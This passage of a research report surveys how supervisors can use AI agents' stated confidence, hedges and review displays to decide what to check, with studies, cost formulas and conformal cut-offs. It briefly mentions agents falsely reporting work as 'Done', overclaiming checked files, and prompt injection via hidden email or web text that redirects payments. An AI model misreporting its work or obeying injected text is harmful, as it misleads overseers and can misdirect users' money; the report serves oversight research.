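With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also mostly overestimated the models, though the choice of questions may explain some of that. The researchers picked questions to cover every level of internal confidence, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 63%, compared with 85% on a larger sample. A reader who correctly expected 85% would therefore have appeared to overestimate the model by 22 points. Question selection doesn't explain the overestimation of PaLM 2, which was about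 as accurate on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across all three models, readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with responses that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". If this carries over to agents, a detailed report will reassure a supervisor whether or not the work is sound.

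Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps, but no participant read a full set of matched answers. Participants saw low, medium and high confidence wording regardless of the model's internal confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the two agreed. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's answers had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.65, so a little over half of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the best cut-offs.

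In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's. Matched wording improved their confidence judgements but didn't make their answers more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Knowing which answer to doubt is of little use to someone who can't find the right one, so a supervisor who can run a test or open a file has more to gain.

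### First-person hedges reduce misplaced trust

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge that was either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

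| | No AI | AI without hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Participant's answer was right | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |
| – when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| – when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 40% | 48% |

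First-person hedges significantly lowered participants' agreement with the AI, confidence in it and willingness to use it, and they raised participants' accuracy by nine points. Almost all of that gain came on questions the AI got wrong. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, none statistically significant compared with the AI that never hedged. Participants who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the AI's own limits (21% against 7%), which may be why those hedges had stronger effects.

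The hedges were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped partly by making people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, participants who had seen first-person hedges on other questions answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for those who never saw a hedge.

### When relying less is a gain

People rely on a model appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. A hedge that lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, so whether it helps depends on how often the model is right.

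On a yes/no question, someone who rejects a wrong answer ends up right, and someone who rejects a right answer ends up wrong. If the model is right on a share $a$ of questions, and hedges lower agreement by $d_W$ on wrong answers and $d_R$ on right ones, the person's accuracy changes by

$$(1 - a)\,d_W - a\,d_R.$$

In Kim and colleagues' impersonal group, a hedge lowered agreement by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and 12 when it was right. With an AI that is right half the time, that raises people's accuracy by about two points. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, hedging its answers at random would lower their accuracy by about nine points. Random hedging would lower accuracy for any AI that is right more than 57% of the time. An experiment with an AI that is wrong half the time therefore makes any measure that increases scepticism look more useful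 than it would be with a more accurate AI.

Hedging mainly on wrong answers would avoid this loss, because $d_R$ applies only to hedged right answers. The better a model's hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones, the more accurate the model can be before hedging starts to do harm.

### The same hedge in different languages

Even a well-placed hedge can mislead if it conveys more or less doubt to readers than it should. Terranova and colleagues compared models' internal, verbalized and perceived confidence in seven languages, but only some of the data on perceived confidence came directly from people. Between seven and ten native speakers of each language rated 80 expressions written by GPT-5 mini. A program then estimated how people would read the output of 23 open models by finding the most similar rated expressions, with an average error of 7.5 percentage points. The study measured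 how confident sentences sound but did not test whether people act on them.

Italian speakers put the AI's confidence at 58% on average, English speakers at 50% and Japanese speakers at 47%, based on the midpoints of the ranges they gave. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest expressions as more confident, and Japanese speakers rated the strongest as less confident. But each language had its own set of phrases, so the Italian average may be higher because GPT-5 mini wrote firmer hedges in Italian.

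On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedges as people would read them, and finally written percentages. On open questions, which were tested on fewer models, hedges did slightly better than token probabilities, but both were very poorly calibrated (ECE of 0.49 and 0.54). Averaged over the methods, models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language except French. Differences between languages remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so they aren't only due to models knowing less in some languages. The rest of the evidence here comes from English readers and may therefore be too favourable for supervisors working in other languages.

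### Do confidence displays change what people check?

A supervisor might check an answer more carefully if they could see which parts were doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people and eight hard medical questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

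People who saw the step-by-step diagram checked the answers less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Some may have taken the diagram as a sign that the answer had already been checked, although the diagram's scores came from the same model as the answer.

Shading uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose about as much when the model was wrong (from 52% to 57%) as when it was right (from 83% to 89%). Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The researchers estimated uncertainty differently for each display, so the level of detail may not have caused these effects. Microsoft's design guidance presents Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges as an example, and the company warns that measures against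 overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

### Reviewing an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on agents. It reports three studies, each with 12 people from a large technology firm, who reviewed work by Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

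The last study compared the agent's usual log with a new display that listed the task's requirements, ticked those the agent had met, and stated its assumptions. Participants judged 48 results with each display, half of which were wrong. Their accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new display, a difference of two results. The published figures imply that participants rejected two fewer correct results with the new display. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display.

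Yet the new display made participants more confident, especially when they accepted a wrong result. With the log, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.6 for the wrong results they accepted and 5.1 for the right ones. With the new display, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7, so their confidence no longer helped distinguish right results from wrong ones. These averages rest on 11 wrong results per display and could easily shift in a larger study.

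The green ticks may be part of the cause. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent had wrongly counted it as met. One participant said the agent "just seems like it's 100% confident". People apparently read a tick the same way as "Done", as an unqualified statement that the requirement had been met.

### Warnings that people stop reading

Agents also interrupt people to ask permission, and many people have stopped reading these prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 agent users reported reading them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. It's impossible to tell how much riskier automatic approval is without knowing how many people use it.

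A record of approvals is a poor measure of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps approving may be tired or under pressure to deliver.

Frequency alone probably doesn't explain why people ignore warnings. In Zhou and colleagues' game, the reliable Marvin hedged about half of its answers, and after 20 rounds players looked up about 99% of the hedged ones. But those hedges always marked a wrong answer, and looking something up carried no penalty. Permission prompts interrupt real work, and many contain little that would help someone decide. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt had shown a command without making clear what it would do. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. These studies didn't vary the frequency of warnings separately from how informative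 they were, so it's unclear which matters more.

### Does experience help?

Players of the Marvin game learned to use its hedges almost perfectly within 20 rounds, because they found out after every choice whether it had been right. Knowing the subject seems to help less than this feedback. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better than others at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it (AUROC of 0.60 against 0.58).

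The evidence on how experience changes people's use of agents is only observational. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. These users also get worse feedback than the players did. Developers don't always discover that a report of "Done" was false, and one who never finds the fault may trust the next report more.

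## How can a supervisor use an agent's confidence to decide what to check?

Checking everything an agent does uses up much of the time the agent saves, so a supervisor has to weigh the cost of each check against the cost of a missed error. Let $p$ be the chance that a piece of work is right. Suppose a review costs $c$ and always catches an error that would otherwise cost $L$. Accepting the work unread costs $(1-p)L$ on average, so a review pays when

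$$(1-p)\,L > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a review costs $20 and a missed error costs $200, it is worth reviewing work that has less than a 90% chance of being right. Skipping the review has an expected loss of $30 when that chance is 85%, but only $10 when it is 95%.

If a reviewer catches only a share $r$ of errors, the cut-off falls to $1 - c/(rL)$, because a less reliable check is worth doing less often. With the same prices and a reviewer who catches half the errors, it falls from 90% to 80%.

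### A hundred patches

The rule depends on the true chance of success, and stated confidence can be a poor substitute. Suppose 35 of 100 patches are correct. At $60 per review, the cut-off is 70%. The agent states at least 70% confidence in 28 of the correct patches and 47 of the wrong ones. A supervisor who follows the rule accepts those 75 patches without review, but only 37% of them are correct, barely above the 35% for all 100.

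| What the supervisor does | Reviews | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 65 | $13,000 |
| Trusts the stated confidence | 25 | 47 | $10,900 |
| Reviews everything | 100 | 0 | $6,000 |

These figures are illustrative. The 35% is GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate in the February 2026 study by Kaddour and colleagues. The 47 wrong patches are based on their finding that ordinary reviewers, across three models, gave 72% of failed patches at least a 70% chance of success. The 28 correct patches are an invented figure. The bug-hunting prompt lowered the share of failed patches rated that highly to 45%, which would leave 29 wrong patches above the cut-off. Even if all 28 correct patches stayed above it, only 49% of the accepted patches would be correct.

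Platt scaling would bring nearly all of these percentages close to 35%, so the supervisor would review everything. That is cheaper here, but they could have made that decision from the agent's success rate alone, and they still wouldn't know which patches to review first.

### Accepting only the surest work

With selective acceptance, a supervisor accepts work above some confidence level and sends the rest for review. A risk-coverage curve shows how well this would have worked on past tasks at every possible cut-off:

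$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{tasks accepted}}{\text{all tasks}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{accepted tasks that are wrong}}{\text{tasks accepted}}.$$

If confidence is informative, risk falls as the supervisor raises the cut-off and accepts less of the agent's work. In the patch example, the curve is almost flat, with a risk of 65% at full coverage and 63% at 75% coverage. Confidence was much more informative for the web-research agents that Li and colleagues tested. About 62% of all their runs failed, compared with about 32% of the runs that ended with at least 90% confidence, which made up 47% of the total. That failure rate is still too high to accept those runs unread in most cases, but the supervisor can use the curve to decide where to spend effort on reviewing or restarting tasks.

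A steep curve may only reflect something simple, such as the step number. In October 2026, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reported that after an agent was trained on recorded runs, the tenth of steps with the highest confidence came from successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output had a higher AUROC than the trained confidence on ALFWorld (0.79 against 0.68) and TextWorld (0.86 against 0.72). Lin and colleagues likewise found, in four models with up to 50 steps, that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A supervisor should draw the same curve for the number of steps, which is easy to record, and rely on the agent's confidence only if its curve is clearly better.

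### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (August 2026), Kudum, Corbett and colleagues told four reviewing models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5) how harmful each kind of error was and let them judge patches, exactly half of which failed their tests. The reviewers could only accept or reject each patch. When accepting a bad patch is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the best policy is to reject any patch with at least a 1 in 11 chance of failing.

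Those costs should affect the decision but not the probability. Yet when the prompt changed the costs from equal to ten-to-one, the probability for the same patch moved by 14 to 17 points on average. That was only 2 to 7 points more than the ordinary variation between calls. In 37 of 80 cases where the evidence favoured the patch, Mistral's model gave the cut-off printed in the prompt as its estimate.

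The reviewers' own decisions led to a loss of between 1.4 and 3.7 units per pair of patches, while rejecting everything would have led to a loss of 1. Applying the cut-off in code, to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, reduced the loss to between 1.0 and 1.1. So a supervisor does better to ask the model only for a probability and apply the cut-off outside the model. But the loss fell because the code rejected nearly every patch. None of the scores was good enough to identify patches that were safe to accept, given the penalties for error.

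### Cut-offs with a guarantee

A cut-off that worked on past tasks may have worked partly by luck. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that allows for this. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, first applied it to planning with language models. One of their robots might hear "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. Their method has five steps:

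1. Collect $N$ example situations and label the right action in each. They used 400.
2. In each situation, have the model write four possible actions, A to D, and add E, "an option not listed here". Read off the probability it gives each letter.
3. Score each example as 1 minus the probability of the right option, so a high score means the model found the right action unlikely.
4. Choose a tolerable failure rate $\epsilon$, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. Call it $\hat{q}$. For $N = 400$ and $\epsilon = 0.15$, it is the 341st.
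5. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With $\hat{q}$ at 0.8, the robot keeps every option in which the model has at least 20% confidence. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 30%, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 90%, only that option remains and the robot acts without asking.

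The guarantee comes from a simple counting argument. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to land at any of 401 places in the order. It lands among the lowest 341 with a probability of 341/401, just over 85%, and whenever it does, the right option is among those the robot keeps. (Ren and colleagues actually set a slightly stricter cut-off, to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)

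This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. If they are poorly calibrated, the agent asks for help more often but doesn't fail more often. In kitchen tasks with an 85% target, PaLM 2-L chose a right plan 87% of the time and needed help in 67% of cases. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, also reached 87% but needed help in 86% of cases.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one example and score it by the lowest probability the model assigned to any correct action. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of tasks in 50 food-sorting trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked a person for help in 92% of the trials.

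The guarantee is an average over new tasks from the same source, so a robot could meet an 85% target while failing every microwave task, if those are rare. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan. The robot often couldn't do so in the kitchen, where 87% of plans were right but only 76% of tasks succeeded. If someone calibrates the robot in kitchens and moves it to a workshop, the counting argument no longer applies, and someone must label workshop examples before the 85% target is meaningful there.

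A supervisor's interventions can also change the tasks. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) had a small model pass about 15% of its decisions, the most uncertain ones, to a larger model. They set the uncertainty cut-off using runs where the small model worked alone, but the small model faces different situations once the larger one has taken over some steps. This mismatch was minor in their April 2026 tests. On household tasks, passing uncertain decisions from Qwen3-80B to GPT-5.2 raised success from 68% to 81%. Passing on randomly chosen decisions raised it to 77%, so most of the benefit came from using a better model some of the time.

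### Guarantees for single actions

*CORA* (April 2026) uses a conformal method to decide which actions a phone-operating agent may take. The method met its risk target on held-out tests.

An average can hide the failures that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, July 2026) examines attacks in which hidden text in an email or web page changes what an agent does. Such text may properly influence the body of a reply, but not the bank account in a payment. Destination fields, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of the fields the agents filled in. If a method limits violations to 1% of all fields, but every violation is in a destination field, about 8% of destination fields (1%/12%) could be compromised.

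Their remedy is a separate cut-off for each kind of field. It needs enough examples of each kind, because the lowest failure rate that $n$ examples can guarantee is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A 1% guarantee therefore requires at least 99 examples, and the researchers never had more than 22 examples for passwords and other credentials. Their cut-offs apply to a detector's score rather than the agent's stated confidence, but the same arithmetic applies to a supervisor who uses one confidence cut-off for both routine edits and payments.

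### Grounds for checking besides confidence

Whether an action is reversible often matters more than how sure the agent is, because it largely determines the cost of an error. If a review costs $20, an edit that someone can undo for $15 never needs one, however unsure the agent is. An irreversible $20,000 payment needs a review unless the chance of success is above 99.9%. Showing that from experience would take about 3,000 payments in a row without an error.

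Tests can settle some doubts, but they vary in quality. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (October 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues had a model write a new test for each software issue and kept the test only if it failed on the unrepaired code. When GPT-5.4's patch still failed the test, the patch was wrong 82% of the time. When the patch passed, it was right only 30% of the time. The paper concludes that a failed test can justify rejecting a patch, but a single pass can't establish that the patch is correct. That is sensible advice, though the contrast is largely due to how many patches were wrong to begin with. About 70% of those that changed any code were wrong, so a pass barely changed the chance that a patch was right, and a failure raised the chance that it was wrong only from about 70% to 82%. Both figures come from only about 20 patches.

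Evidence attached to a claim helps if the reader can check it. One patch was supposed to make the web framework Django reject values other than true and false. The agent added a sensible-looking condition and a test for it, but Python treats 1 as equal to true, so 1 still got through. When GPT-4.1 reviewed patches using organised but unchecked notes on what each might be missing, it caught 69% of the bad patches and rejected 62% of the good ones. With the official test results, it made no errors on 122 patches, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B caught 98% of the bad ones without rejecting a good one. The second result is partly circular, since the same tests defined which patches were good, but it does suggest that a supervisor gains more from a command they can rerun than from a longer explanation or a bigger reviewing model.

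A second model is cheap enough to review everything. In November 2026, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 Django patches. All 90 had passed their original tests, but 55 were wrong. At high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. Each model rejected two to four of the 35 correct patches. The models may be somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest, because 32 of the wrong patches failed a test of something that the issue may not require.

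In ordinary use, fewer patches would be wrong. Shen and colleagues estimate that 83.3% of test-passing Django patches are correct, and that Opus's approval raises this to 91.2%. If a human review costs $20 and an error costs $200, that puts an approved patch above the 90% cut-off for skipping review. For 100 patches, a person who reviews only what Opus rejects would do about 14 reviews and miss about eight errors. The total cost would be roughly $1,810, including $12 for the model, compared with $2,000 for reviewing everything. The saving is small, and it is uncertain because sampling error in Opus's acceptance of wrong patches means the 91.2% could be anywhere from about 89% to 93%.

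Asking the same reviewer again may add little, since Opus reached the same verdict in all 20 reviews it repeated. But when two reviews of a patch disagree, the patch deserves attention. *SecProbe* (September 2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rate 353 security patches twice on a scale from 0 to 100. Experts examined the 41 patches whose ratings differed by more than 20 points and found 29 incomplete. They found only eight incomplete among 100 patches that had passed their tests. This comparison overstates the value of disagreement if some of the 41 had already failed a test.

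Agreement between models is weak evidence that their predictions are correct. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models predicted whether a task would succeed before any work began. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

### When one agent relies on another

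Many agents hand parts of a task to subagents, and the confidence the main agent reports can leave out a subagent's doubt. Suppose a subagent is 60% sure that nothing uses an old payment function, but reports only that it is unused. The main agent is 95% sure that it can safely delete an unused function, so it deletes this one and reports 95% confidence. The chance that the deletion is safe is actually $0.6 \times 0.95 = 57\%$. A supervisor who checks only work reported with less than 90% confidence would accept the deletion without checking it.

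In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent's uncertainty is lost when it passes on a search query, tool call or form field, because each has room for only one choice. The receiving agent can't tell a near-tie from a firm decision. In their June 2026 experiments, attaching an uncertainty signal made the receiving agent less overconfident in every model they tested.

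They argue that a single number is too little, because the next agent can't tell from it whether the doubt concerns the source, the request or the choice of tool. *LProp* (November 2026) similarly argues that a bare score leaves out the alternatives a later step would need to revise the decision. Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the first model's internal state. A human supervisor can't read that, so a sentence giving the reason for the doubt is probably more useful.

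Agents can also learn to use each other's confidence. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) trained one agent to send a probability with its answer and a second agent to decide whether to rely on that answer or search again. To encourage the second agent to use the probability, they gave more weight in training to the words in its output whose likelihood changed when they hid the probability. The pair was more accurate than either a single agent or a pair that passed no confidence. Passing work along without confidence lowered accuracy. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several documents, a pair trained only for accuracy got 43% right, compared with 47% for a single agent trained the same way.

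*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) found that the value of an uncertainty signal depends on whether it can detect the main kind of failure in a task. A subagent that hasn't noticed that it left files unopened, as probably happened often in OverclaimBench, has no uncertainty to report. The supervisor needs to see the subagent's tool calls to check a claim like "all files reviewed".

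### Measuring confidence on local tasks

Published results come from other tasks and often from older models, so a supervisor has to measure the agent on their own work. A simple log is enough, if it records the following for each task before anyone knows the outcome:

- the model version, its settings and the exact wording of the request for confidence
- the kind of task and what an error would cost
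- the stated confidence, and the point in the run when the agent gave it
- the number of steps, as a baseline for comparison

After checking a task, the supervisor should record the outcome and how long the check took. A supervisor who reviews only low-confidence work will never learn how often high-confidence work fails. They should also review a random sample of the work they would otherwise accept without checking, such as one task in ten, and count each sampled task as ten when calculating success rates.

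Outcomes are easy to mislabel. Before starting, the supervisor should write down what counts as success, and whoever judges the work shouldn't see the agent's confidence. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels against written rules and changed 11. Eight correct patches had been marked wrong, mostly because a test required a detail that the issue never mentioned. Three patches marked correct failed on an input that no test had tried. Rechecking every label was important because, if they had rechecked only the cases where the reviewing model's verdict differed from the label, corrections could only have made the model look better.

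The table shows how little a small log can establish. Each range is a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate.

| Observed success rate | 20 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30–70% | 37–63% | 40–60% |
| 70% | 48–85% | 56–81% | 60–78% |
| 90% | 70–97% | 79–96% | 83–94% |

A hundred tasks are enough to identify an agent that states 73% confidence but succeeds 35% of the time. They are too few to establish whether an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, especially since it will state 90% on only some of them. If the agent stated 90% on 20 tasks and got 18 right, its true success rate at that level could be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

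Discrimination is even harder to estimate. With 100 tasks, the interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC ran from 0.46 to 0.70, and with 50 it would be about 1.4 times as wide. A supervisor with so few results can still check whether the work they plan to accept unread is good enough. If 29 randomly chosen pieces of that work are all right, the supervisor can be 95% confident that less than 10% of it is wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 pieces, all of them right. A new model version can behave quite differently, so the count should start again after an upgrade.
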